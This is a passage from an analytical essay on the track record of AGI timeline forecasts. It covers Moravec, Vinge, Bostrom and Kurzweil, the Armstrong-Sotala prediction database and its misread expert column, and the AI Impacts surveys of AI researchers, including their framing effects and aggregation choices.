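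Later events have supported Moravec on this point. Language models acquire their knowledge by training on enormous amounts of text, so the knowledge problem turned out to be largely a computing problem. He also foresaw that companies would train systems on supercomputers and then copy the results to many smaller machines. But people had to invent the training methods, and his price curve could not show when they would.

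### How Moravec's forecasts turned out

The hardware forecasts were very accurate. In *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10 trillion operations per second. At the time, he scaled up from the retina by neuron count rather than by volume. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010. He later reported that Virginia Tech had reached it in 2004 with 1,100 Macintosh computers, for about $6 million.

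Moravec's 1998 forecast of 100 trillion instructions per second in a home computer before 2030 has also roughly come true. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 money. It performs about 100 trillion arithmetic operations per second, although only on work that splits into many identical steps. But it has only about 32,000 megabytes of memory, far less than the 100 million Moravec thought a human-like machine would need.

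Armstrong and colleagues suggest a test that helps explain this success, which is to ask whether a trend would still have held if history had gone slightly differently. They find it hard to think of a plausible way to break Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, as long as technological civilization survives. The arrival of a particular idea in AI research seems much easier to delay or bring forward.

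Predictions that faster hardware would lead to human-level intelligence have been less accurate. The fastest supercomputers passed 100 trillion operations per second in 2005, and more than twenty years later no machine matches people across the full range of tasks. Moravec had argued in advance that nobody would use a $20 million computer to do the work of one person. That may explain the first few years of the delay, but AI companies now train their models on machines that cost far more than $20 million, so price was not the only obstacle.

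The clearest failure is in robotics. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected that by 2010 there would be robots as big as people, with roughly the abilities of a lizard, that could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. He thought 5,000 MIPS would be enough for them. He correctly predicted small robot vacuum cleaners, but the larger robots did not appear, even though computers that fast were cheap well before 2010.

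Moravec also expected robots to develop in roughly the order that animals did, from lizard to mouse to monkey, with powerful reasoning coming last. AI systems instead learned to prove difficult theorems before any robot could reliably tidy an unfamiliar house. He had written in the same article that his assumption would be wrong if robots with enough computing power to match a whole brain still lacked some human or animal skill. Robots are improving at household work, so it is too early to say that they cannot learn it, but the skill has lagged well behind the computing power he thought it needed.

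### Vinge and Bostrom

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, was more explicit about his uncertainty. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, based largely on the steady improvement of hardware. To be more specific, he added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity because he thought existing ways of predicting the future would stop working after it.

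His milestone is broader than AGI. It would be reached if a computer network "woke up", if people became superhuman through close links with computers, or if biologists improved the human brain. He gave no probabilities, and "surprised" could mean he saw a 20% chance or a 2% chance.

Vinge understood that fast hardware might not be enough. He expected many false starts with the software, so thinking machines would arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than the brain. He also reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in 10 to 40 years. A minority thought single neurons might do far more computing than people assumed, which could leave the computers of 1992 ten billion times too weak. If computing power doubled every 18 months, closing that gap would take about 50 years, until 2042.

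*Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013) reprints notes from 2003 in which Vinge stood by his range. By then he considered the strongest counterargument to be that people might never manage to organize such complex software. He expressed this as a half-joking law that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If each tenfold increase in power adds one unit of effectiveness, a millionfold increase adds only six, and a curve like Moravec's would lead to a very slow improvement in intelligence.

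In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) outlined a case for superhuman AI "within the first third of the next century", or by about the end of 2033. In an earlier version, Bostrom (1997) defined superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the most capable people in nearly all fields, including creative scientific work, wisdom and social skill.

Bostrom took his low estimate of the brain's computing power, 100 trillion operations per second, from Moravec. His high estimate, for a simulation of every neuron, was 100,000 trillion. He expected supercomputers to reach the high figure between 2015 and 2024, and they did in about 2018. People often cite his paper as a prediction of superintelligence by 2033, but Bostrom explained in a postscript that he had only been making the case for that date. Taking everything into account, he put the probability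 at less than 50%.

### Kurzweil and his graders

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the most detailed forecasts of the decade in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He put the brain at 20,000 trillion calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure, and expected a $1,000 computer to match it by 2019. A graphics card costing about that much in 2019 performed roughly 13 trillion, about 1,500 times too few. He also predicted that by 2029 computers would routinely pass apparently valid versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, though he expected people to still be arguing about whether machines had matched human intelligence in all its diversity.

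The book also described everyday life and technology in 2009, so others have been able to check some of Kurzweil's forecasts. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong broke the predictions into 172 statements and recruited volunteers to grade them, giving each volunteer a list in random order. Eighteen people signed up and nine did the work, rating each statement from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with 3 for "cannot decide". They rated about 30% of the statements simply true, and their verdicts overall were about evenly divided between right and wrong. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*, Armstrong called this pretty good for predictions made ten years ahead.

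Kurzweil graded himself much more generously. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he counted 108 predictions and judged 89 of them "entirely correct" by the end of 2009 and another 13 essentially correct, or 94% in total. Armstrong and colleagues considered the predictions surprisingly good but the self-assessment very inaccurate, which made them doubt his later predictions.

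Some of the gap comes from vague wording. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out that charitable readers will accept a vague prediction as basically true and others will not. Another reader required every part of a prediction to be right and gave Kurzweil a score of only 10% to 20%. The volunteers were not neutral either, since Armstrong found them on two internet forums, but they had less at stake than Kurzweil did.

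Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. The results were considerably worse, with more than half of the verdicts plainly "false". Some people had suggested Kurzweil was right about what would happen but too early, and that most of his 2009 predictions had come true by 2019. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) proposes a way to test this. His predictions for 2019 should look good in 2029 if he is always about ten years early, or in 2039 if he expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does.

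Adding ten years to Kurzweil's 2029 forecast gives 2039. Since he made it thirty years ahead, doubling the wait gives 2059. Neither correction necessarily applies to AI, because most of the graded statements were about other things, and skill at predicting consumer gadgets may not carry over. His score will also tend to rise over time even if his dates were poor, because many of his predictions stay true once they have come true.

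### Which dates are still open

| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10 trillion operations per second for $10 million | before 2010 | right |
| Moravec, 1988 | human equivalence in machines | 2028 | open |
| Moravec, 1988 | robots with human intelligence are common | 2038 | open |
| Vinge, 1993 | greater-than-human intelligence | within 30 years (2023) | wrong |
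| Vinge, 1993 | the same | 2005 to 2030 | open |
| Moravec, 1998 | 100 trillion instructions per second in home computers | before 2030 | roughly right |
| Bostrom, 1998 | superintelligence (the case for it) | by about 2033 | open |
| Moravec, 1999 | person-sized robots that do simple chores | 2010 | wrong |
| Moravec, 1999 | freely moving robot with human intellect | 2040 | open |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | $1,000 computer matches the brain | 2019 | wrong |
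| Kurzweil, 1999 | computers routinely pass the Turing test | 2029 | open |

Kurzweil's remaining forecast is probably the easiest to meet. Chatbots can already pass for people in short conversations, so the outcome depends mostly on how long and probing the test is. Vinge's and Bostrom's forecasts don't require robots. Vinge's would come true if an AI clearly surpassed the best people at intellectual work by the end of 2030, though people might disagree about whether a system with a few glaring weaknesses counts. Bostrom's definition is stricter because it also requires better judgment and social skills than the most capable people have.

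Moravec's forecasts are the most demanding in another way, because they require machines to perceive, move around and handle objects as well as reason. If AI surpasses every scientist by 2028 but cannot cook in a stranger's kitchen, Vinge will have been right and Moravec's 2028 forecast will have been wrong.

These forecasts could still turn out far better than those of the 1960s. If machines reach human equivalence in 2030, Moravec will have been off by two years on a forecast made more than forty years ahead. Simon predicted in 1960 that it would happen within twenty years, when it would actually have taken seventy.

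Even so, a success would be only moderately strong evidence for the method. Suppose Vinge was 90% sure of his range. Someone in 1993 who thought the event equally likely in each of the next hundred years would have given the 26 years from 2005 to 2030 a 26% chance. If the event happens by the end of 2030, the likelihood ratio in favor of Vinge's forecast is 90 to 26, or about 3.5. Several successes together would also be weaker evidence than they seem, because Vinge and Bostrom both drew on Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power and all four men relied on the same trend in the price of computing.

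## The database of 95 predictions and its error

The best-known old forecasts may not be typical, because people remember and repeat the boldest ones. Armstrong and Sotala tried to avoid this problem in 2012 by studying as many predictions as possible. They used a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled for the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The database contained 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, and 95 of them indicated when human-level AI would arrive.

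### Turning statements into years

Few of the 95 gave a year with a probability attached. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using these rules:

- If the predictor gave a range, he took the midpoint.
- If the predictor gave a year with a 50% probability, he took that year.
- If the source was a survey, he took the answer of the median expert.
- If the predictor dated only a partial AI or a superintelligent one, he used that date unchanged.

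Phrases such as "within thirty years" required a judgment call because they could describe either a range or a deadline. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a reanalysis by a research group that studies AI forecasts, notes that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could be recorded as dates fifty years apart, although the speakers probably meant much the same thing.

Armstrong (2012) admitted in *AI timeline predictions*, a blog post on the same data, that some of his choices were "somewhat arbitrary". He also noted that many people in the early days of computing said AI was impossible. Those claims have no date, so they are missing from the 95, which is another reason early opinion looks more optimistic than it was. When he released the data in *AI timeline prediction data*, he encouraged readers to work out their own dates and mentioned that the sample included his own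 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he no longer believed.

### What the paper reported

Experts' predicted dates commonly differed by fifty years, and seven predictions fell after 2100. Excluding those seven, the standard deviation was still 26 years, according to the 2014 follow-up by Armstrong and colleagues.

The predictions most often put AI about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions that the 2012 paper attributed to experts, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) attributed to non-experts. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and they had a similar pattern of waiting times. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there was no sign that expertise improved the predictions, and that recent predictions probably suffered from the same biases as the failed ones.

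They also tested whether people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

### The misread column

The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet didn't record who was an expert. Eight of its columns described how each person had reached their prediction, with labels such as "causal model" and "outside view". The "expert authority" column seems to have marked predictions that relied on an expert's unexplained judgment, whether the predictor's own or someone else's. It had 62 entries, exactly the number of experts in the paper.

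Both authors agreed that this was an error. Sotala explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that he had coded the data and that the error came from a misunderstanding about what his codes meant.

The paper had therefore put experts who gave no reasons in the same group as non-experts who relied on experts, and compared that group with everyone else. Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article about Shakey, counted as an expert, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter did not. Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and two others appeared in both groups because they had made several predictions and explained only some of them. These repeat entries made up just over a tenth of the data, so they were only part of the problem.

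| Result from 2012 | Status after the correction |
| --- | --- |
| Predictions differ widely, often by fifty years | stands for the whole set |
| 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) are 16 to 25 years ahead | stands |
| 21 of 62 experts and 13 of 33 non-experts are in that range | falls, because the groups are wrong |
| Experts and non-experts are indistinguishable | falls |
| Failed predictions have waiting times like the rest | stands as a description, but the conclusion about shared errors does not follow |
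| Predictors do not cluster around their own expected deaths | stands |

Sotala argued that the error did not undermine the paper's overall conclusion that experts are poor at predicting when AI will arrive. That conclusion still rested on the wide disagreement among predictions, the many failed predictions and the psychological research on expertise. He was right that the error affected none of these, although the failed predictions are weaker evidence than they seem.

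### What the groups look like in the cleaned data

AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey summaries, predictions that were not about general AI, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. It also added a few missing predictions, for a total of 65. Under Armstrong's method, the median date stayed at 2030. AI Impacts then sorted the predictors by field, separating people who worked specifically on AGI from other AI researchers, but it did not rerun the 2012 tests.

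The first two columns of figures in the table below cover predictions made since 2000, and the medians use AI Impacts' own reading of each statement. The last two columns come from a new analysis by Armstrong, which Grace published with her correction.

| Group | Predictions | Median date | 10 to 25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
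| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 6 | about 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The groups no longer look alike. AGI researchers expected human-level AI 18 years earlier than their colleagues did, and the "others" expected it fifty years later than those colleagues. However, the groups are tiny, and 54% of the AGI researchers is only seven people.

AGI researchers may predict earlier dates than other groups because they know something the others don't. But AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* describes another possible cause. Suppose a thousand equally well-informed students guess when AGI will arrive, and the most optimistic tenth choose to work on it. AGI researchers will then name earlier dates than everyone else, even if they have learned nothing extra. AI Impacts could not separate the two explanations, but thought the bias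 was probably no larger than the gaps between the groups' predictions. The gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers was roughly two decades.

So the correction removed the evidence that experts do no better than other people, but the cleaned data don't show that they do better.

### Always twenty years away

More than a third of the 95 predictions put AI about twenty years away, whoever made them. This fits the common joke that AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala mention the cynical explanation that such a date makes a researcher's work sound relevant but will not embarrass them during their career. It is much less clear that this clustering is a lasting habit or a bias.

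The 15 failed predictions can't establish a habit because short predictions fail first, as AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains. If in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000 one person predicts AI in 10 years, a second in 20 and a third in 30, six of the nine predictions will have failed by the end of 2010: all three 10-year predictions, two of the 20-year ones and one of the 30-year ones. Half of the failures are 10-year predictions, compared with a third of the whole set. So if people's habits never change, failed predictions should be shorter on average than the rest. A close resemblance between the two groups would suggest that recent predictors named long waits less often than earlier ones.

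AI Impacts compared old predictions with new ones directly, which is a better test. It found that waiting times before and after 2000 were similar, and that the remaining differences could easily be due to chance. But most of the predictions were made within about twenty years of one another, so this is little evidence that waiting times have always been similar. The six predictions from before 1980 all gave waiting times shorter than the overall median of 30 years. That would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, which suggests that the founders of AI were unusually optimistic.

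A constant waiting time can also be reasonable. Someone who gives AGI a 3.4% chance of arriving in each year, if it hasn't arrived already, will always have a median 20 years away. Their median date moves one year later with every year that passes without AGI, but they aren't being evasive. The objection to such a forecaster is that they have learned nothing from decades of research about how close AGI is.

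### Just before the predictor's death

The other popular theory came from the MIT researcher Pattie Maes. She collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers, and found that the dates matched the years the predictors would turn seventy. The journalist Joel Garreau noticed a similar hope about other technologies. Kelly's *The Maes-Garreau Point* turned their hunches into a "law" that most favorable predictions fall within the predictor's lifetime. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports that nobody kept Maes's data.

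In the cleaned data, the correlation between people's ages and their predicted waiting times for AI is −0.017, or practically zero. If people dated AI to the end of their own lives, waiting times would shrink steadily with age. Among people who expected to live to 80, a 30-year-old would put AI 50 years away and a 70-year-old only 10. Together with the 12 predictions out of 55, the lack of correlation is good evidence against the theory for human-level AI. The theory may still be true of mind copying, which offers a more direct escape from death.

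### How the sample was gathered

Luke Muehlhauser helped commission the database, but by 2016 he was warning against drawing strong conclusions from it. He found that about 70% of the 65 individual forecasts came from three groups: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from the futurists of the 1990s mailing lists, and 23 from people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Kruel's interviewees were varied and included the mathematician Timothy Gowers and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. But most of the interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website MIRI had created, and MIRI had also paid for the search for forecasts. Muehlhauser thought searchers with contacts in machine learning might have found quite different forecasts.

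MIRI acknowledged that people who thought AI was imminent were more likely to make public predictions, which may also have been true in the founders' time.

The way researchers record predictions can add to the problem. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of a bet between Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The database included Kurzweil's "yes" but not Kapor's "no". It also contained several predictions of exactly 70 years, apparently from people who had chosen "within 70 years" over "much later" and "never". The 70-year figure came from the question, and the database left out the people who gave the other two answers.

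Surveys give a rough idea of the size of this bias, because they also reach people who would never have volunteered a date. AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements by similar people in seven cases. The survey dates were clearly later in three, by 7 to 23 years, and roughly the same in the other four. AI Impacts estimated the overall effect at less than a decade.

The 1972 survey fits this pattern. *Self assessment in expert AI predictions*, a blog post comparing it with the database, found that the survey's respondents were more pessimistic than people who published predictions. Under Armstrong's rule for surveys, however, all 67 respondents count as a single entry in the database, with the same weight as one speech.

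### A wide spread but no hit rate

The database is most useful as evidence of disagreement. If two forecasts are fifty years apart, at least one must be wrong by 25 years or more. The same reasoning applies to the whole set. If the dates have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and AGI arrives in year $T$, their root-mean-square error (a typical error that gives extra weight to large misses) is

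$$\sqrt{s^2 + (m - T)^2}.$$

This is at least $s$, which was 26 years even with the most distant dates excluded. Anyone who picked one of these predictions at random should have expected it to be wrong by decades, whenever AGI arrives.

Some of that spread comes from people predicting different things. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* cites two of Kruel's interviewees as examples. The AI researcher Pei Wang took "roughly as good as humans" to mean that a machine would process information by roughly the same principles as a person, while Nils Nilsson asked when AI could do around 80% of human jobs. AI Impacts also cautions that the combined forecast could be informative even though most individual forecasts are far off, but the selection effects make that doubtful.

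Any group of AGI forecasters has a hit rate of zero until AGI exists, so the fact that 15 predictions had failed by 2012 and none had come true doesn't show how accurate the forecasters are as a group. Suppose AGI arrives in 2030, and half of all forecasters had always said 2030 while the rest had named earlier years. At the end of 2029, every forecast that had come due would have failed, but a year later half of all the forecasts would be exactly right.

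The score also depends on which statements count as predictions. In 2015, Grace observed in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three quarters of the answers to the 1972 survey had not yet proved wrong. By the end of 2022, nearly 60% had proved wrong. The other 42% of respondents had correctly expected to wait more than fifty years, but a list of predicted arrival dates cannot count their answers as successes.

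## The survey of AI researchers and its unstable median

Surveys avoid much of the selection that distorts a list of published predictions. The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In its best-known result, researchers in 2023 gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. Sarma and colleagues, writing for decisionmakers in early 2026, used that date as the current expert estimate. But the 2023 survey also contains medians of 2040, 2057 and 2116 for what seems to be nearly the same event.

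### Who answers and how

The survey goes to people who have recently published at leading AI venues. The 2016 and 2022 rounds covered two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The 2023 round added three more conferences and a journal, which roughly quadrupled the number of respondents.

| Round | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
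| June to August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The fourth round, in December 2024, had 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts published the results more than a year later, in 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with a subtitle that describes advanced AI as "sooner than we thought".

To keep the survey short, the researchers give each person only some of the questions. In 2023, 1,714 people estimated a date for HLMI and 774 for FAOL. The survey also listed 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, and each task received about 250 estimates. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories would need less than a year to make AI do it.

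The questions about dates come in two forms, and each respondent gets the same form throughout. Half of the respondents estimate the number of years until the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half get fixed dates and give a probability for each. According to AI Impacts, the dates for HLMI were 10, 20 and 40 years ahead.

Either way, each person supplies three points on a curve. The researchers fit a gamma distribution to them, which is a type of curve that starts at zero and has a long tail to the right. It has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually passes near the three points but not exactly through them. If $F_i(t)$ is the chance that respondent $i$ gives to HLMI within $t$ years, the forecast for all $n$ respondents is

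$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t),$$

and the headline median is the point where $\bar F(t)$ reaches 50%. In 2023 that was 24 years ahead, or 2047.

This median may not match what a typical respondent believes. Suppose three people give HLMI a 95%, a 30% and a 25% chance of arriving within 24 years. The average is 50%, although two of the three think HLMI is unlikely to arrive by then.

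### Different wordings, different dates

In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast of respondents who named years for HLMI reached a 50% chance in 2040. The forecast of those who gave probabilities for fixed dates reached it in 2057, 17 years later. Respondents were assigned to the two question forms at random, so both groups should have held much the same beliefs despite the gap in their forecasts.

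Asking about fixed dates also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022, so the framing effect is not an accident of one sample. Grace and colleagues do not know which form of the question is more accurate, so they cannot correct for the bias and instead give the two forms equal weight. The 2047 forecast is therefore a compromise between two dates 17 years apart, and a survey that used only one form would have reported a different date.

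The gap between HLMI and FAOL is much larger, even though the two milestones are nearly the same in principle. In 2023, respondents put FAOL 69 years after HLMI, and the gap also exceeded sixty years in the two earlier rounds. The forecasts are fairly close at the 10% level, which respondents put at 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL, but the gap widens at higher probabilities.

Grace and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the gap. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That difference could explain the whole gap only if respondents thought a very long disruption was likely, which seems doubtful. The FAOL question also came after others that asked respondents to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then to name an occupation they expected to be among the last automated.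 Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles that the phrase "every task" did not bring to mind.

Some respondents may also have dated FAOL to when companies would actually replace their workers, even though both definitions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". A busy researcher halfway through a questionnaire could plausibly make this mistake, because specialists who study these forecasts have made it too. The review by Sarma and colleagues describes the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

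A third, indirect estimate came from asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they joined it. If a field had covered a fifth of the distance in five years, it would need another 20 years at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, close to the direct answers for HLMI and far from those for FAOL.

| Basis of the 2023 estimate | Years ahead | Year |
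| --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI, respondents name the years | 17 | 2040 |
| Progress in respondents' own fields, extended at the same speed | 19 | 2042 |
| HLMI, both forms combined | 24 | 2047 |
| HLMI, respondents give probabilities for fixed dates | 34 | 2057 |
| FAOL, both forms combined | 93 | 2116 |

Someone with a settled belief about when machines will outperform people should answer all of these questions similarly. The differences suggest that many respondents had no such belief and formed one while answering, based on whatever the question brought to mind. This would be unsurprising, since few AI researchers' jobs require them to predict when HLMI will arrive.

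### Changes between rounds

From 2022 to 2023, the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier. According to AI Impacts, the date for automating the job of AI researcher moved by about 25 years. Sampling error is a poor explanation. Grace and colleagues tested the HLMI answers of the people who had named years, and found that a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 10,000 surveys if opinions had not changed. Asking about fixed dates produces later forecasts, but the people asked that way in 2023 still gave a wait of 34 years, shorter than the 37 years that AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reported for both forms of the question together.

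Researchers had evidently changed their minds, and with good reason, since OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two rounds. A forecast that changes with the evidence is better than one that never changes. Oddly, though, they changed their minds very little about particular tasks. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, the forecast dates moved only one year earlier on average, and eleven of them moved later.

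This contrast is partly arithmetic, because respondents expected most of the tasks within ten years, and those dates could not have moved 13 years earlier. The list also kept tasks that AI could arguably do already, such as writing a good high school history essay. It is fairer to compare the proportion by which each wait shrank. If a task's expected date moved from 2032 in the 2022 survey to 2031 in the 2023 survey, the wait fell from ten years to eight, or by a fifth. The wait for HLMI shrank by more than a third, so by this measure opinion about HLMI moved almost twice as much as opinion about the tasks, rather than thirteen times as much.

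The changes since 2016 are harder to explain, because the forecasts moved in opposite directions. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compare across rounds, 15 had later dates in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016, while HLMI had an earlier one. Some task dates had to move later because AI still couldn't do things in 2022 that had been expected by 2020. But someone who finds that most of the steps are taking longer than expected would not usually move the finishing date earlier.

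The HLMI forecast had moved by only one year in the previous six, from 2061 in the 2016 round to 2060 in the 2022 round, even though that period included the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the release of GPT-3. AI Impacts originally reported the 2022 result as 2059, and small changes to the code and data cleaning later made it 2060. Those changes moved the date by as much as it had moved between the two rounds.

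Different people answered each round, so a shift in the median could come from individuals changing their minds or from a change in the sample. To address this, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, resurveyed people in 2019 who had taken the 2016 survey. The group's median forecast for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076. Three years of that delay could reflect the three years that had passed without HLMI, but the other 11 came while AI research was, by most accounts, going well. In 2023, the main survey's median was 2047, 29 years earlier than this group's.

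The median also depends on who responds. Grace and colleagues found that people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. If their share of the sample rose from 30% to 50%, the combined date might move about two years earlier even if no one changed their mind. Changes in the sample probably explain little of the 13-year shift, because researchers from the four venues added in 2023 gave similar answers to those from the original two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reduces the problem by using the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions a standing group repeatedly.

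### How the analysis changes the headline

After researchers answer the survey, an analyst still has to decide how to combine their answers. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 data and made four choices differently. He rated how much each choice mattered and how confident he was that it was an improvement.

| Adamczewski's choice | Effect | His confidence that it is an improvement |
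| --- | --- | --- |
| Show the range of individual responses | high | very high |
| Combine the HLMI and FAOL answers | high | moderate |
| Take the median of people's probabilities, not the mean | high | very low |
| Allow curves more flexible than the gamma | minimal | high |

He combined HLMI and FAOL because they describe nearly the same achievement, so the difference between them is better treated as uncertainty about one date than as two separate forecasts. The combined forecast had a median of 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The published HLMI forecast gave a slightly more than 50% chance by 2048. A government deciding whether to prepare for human-level AI by mid-century would therefore get a probability about two and a half times as high from the published forecast as from his, though both use the same survey.

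Combining the two questions cannot produce so low a figure by itself. Even if the FAOL answers gave 0% by 2048, averaging them equally with the HLMI answers, which give 50%, would still produce 25%. The rest of the reduction presumably comes from the third choice. If five people gave HLMI a 0%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 72% chance of arriving by 2030, the mean would be 16%, almost all of it from one person, while the median would be 2%.

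Neither method is clearly right. With the mean, a few confident respondents can account for most of the early probability, and if they misunderstood the question, their error distorts the result. Taking the median removes their influence, even if only they have noticed something important. Adamczewski's very low confidence in the median seems appropriate, but it means there is almost no reason to choose the median over the mean, even though the choice has a large effect on the headline result. Both methods also leave the framing effect unresolved, because pooling more answers cannot show which wording produced the better ones.

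### A test from mathematics

One of the 39 tasks, solving "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics" such as a Millennium Prize problem, has already produced a clear test. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000. In 2023 respondents put the task 27 years away, in 2050, the longest wait for any task on the list. The 2024 respondents' median was later still, at about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

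In September 2026, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids and gases. The 2023 respondents had expected AI to take nine times as long as it did to solve such a problem. The 2024 respondents had expected to wait almost thirty years, and the wait was less than two. In the 14 months between the two rounds, the forecast date had moved four years later.

A median of 2050 does not mean that respondents ruled out 2026. Suppose their combined forecast had the simplest gamma shape, in which the chance is the same in every year until the event happens. With a median 27 years away, the probability of success within three years would be

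$$1 - 2^{-3/27} \approx 7\%.$$

The same calculation for the 2024 round gives about 4% by September 2026. Events with a 7% chance do happen, so one such miss doesn't prove bad judgment. But a forecaster who had given this outcome a 35% chance would now be favored over the survey by a likelihood ratio of five.

On a related task, respondents predicted that AI would take 22 years, until 2045, to produce theorems good enough for today's top mathematics journals. But Todd notes that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. This second error adds less evidence than an error about an unrelated ability would, because both forecasts underestimated the same ability.

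Respondents also got the order wrong. They expected AI to install the electrical wiring in a new house after 17 years, before it could prove publishable theorems, but AI mastered the mathematics first. Moravec had made a similar mistake in the 1990s when he expected powerful reasoning to come last. The FAOL answers contain another sign of this mistake. When respondents named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, they most often chose computer and mathematical jobs, with 91 answers, compared with 56 for healthcare practitioners and 49 for managers. AI researchers may have been especially aware of how hard their own kind of work is.

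Hardly anyone else anticipated this either. Todd, who expected faster progress than most forecasters, had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who predicted it. Schmidt did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Armstrong and Sotala had warned, using the Riemann hypothesis as an example, that nobody can predict when a missing insight will come. Their warning has held up better than the survey's median. A forecaster who took it seriously would have spread the probability widely over near and distant years, since the warning gave no reason to expect either.

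HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on the slowest one. The error in the mathematics forecast therefore doesn't imply that HLMI will also arrive 24 years earlier than the survey forecast. Respondents who thought mathematics was the slowest task now have reason to expect HLMI sooner. But the same error shows that they were poor judges of which tasks are slow, and the slowest could be something like wiring a house, where progress in mathematics has little direct bearing.

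### What the survey is good for

Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the survey's methodology because of misunderstandings. A strong point in the survey's favor is that most of its instabilities are public only because her team looked for them. The researchers assigned different wordings at random, kept asking about both HLMI and FAOL even when the answers clashed, and released the anonymized data that Adamczewski reanalyzed. If they had asked about HLMI in only one form, they could have published 2040 with no sign of a problem. Other AGI forecasts may depend just as heavily on wording without anyone having checked.

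A larger sample helps less than it appears to. Quadrupling the number of respondents halves random sampling error, and the 2023 round has a narrower confidence interval than the 2022 round. But Grace and colleagues point out that this interval measures how precisely they know the average opinion, and that respondents' opinions had not converged. More respondents also can't remove an error that most of them share, such as the one about mathematics.

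Low participation is a more serious concern. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) put the 2023 response rate at 15%, which implies about 18,500 invitations, and suspected that researchers unconcerned about AI risk had been less likely to open the survey. If half of the respondents hold some view, they make up 7.5% of everyone invited, so the share among all invited researchers could in principle be anything from 7.5% to 92.5%.

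The real error is almost certainly much smaller than that. Grace and colleagues checked for participation bias and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about characteristics the team could look up for everyone it invited, but it can't show whether people who expected early dates were more likely to reply than people of the same background who expected late ones. Low participation also affects comparisons within the survey less. It can't explain why one wording doubled the estimated wait for HLMI, because the same kind of volunteers answered both versions.

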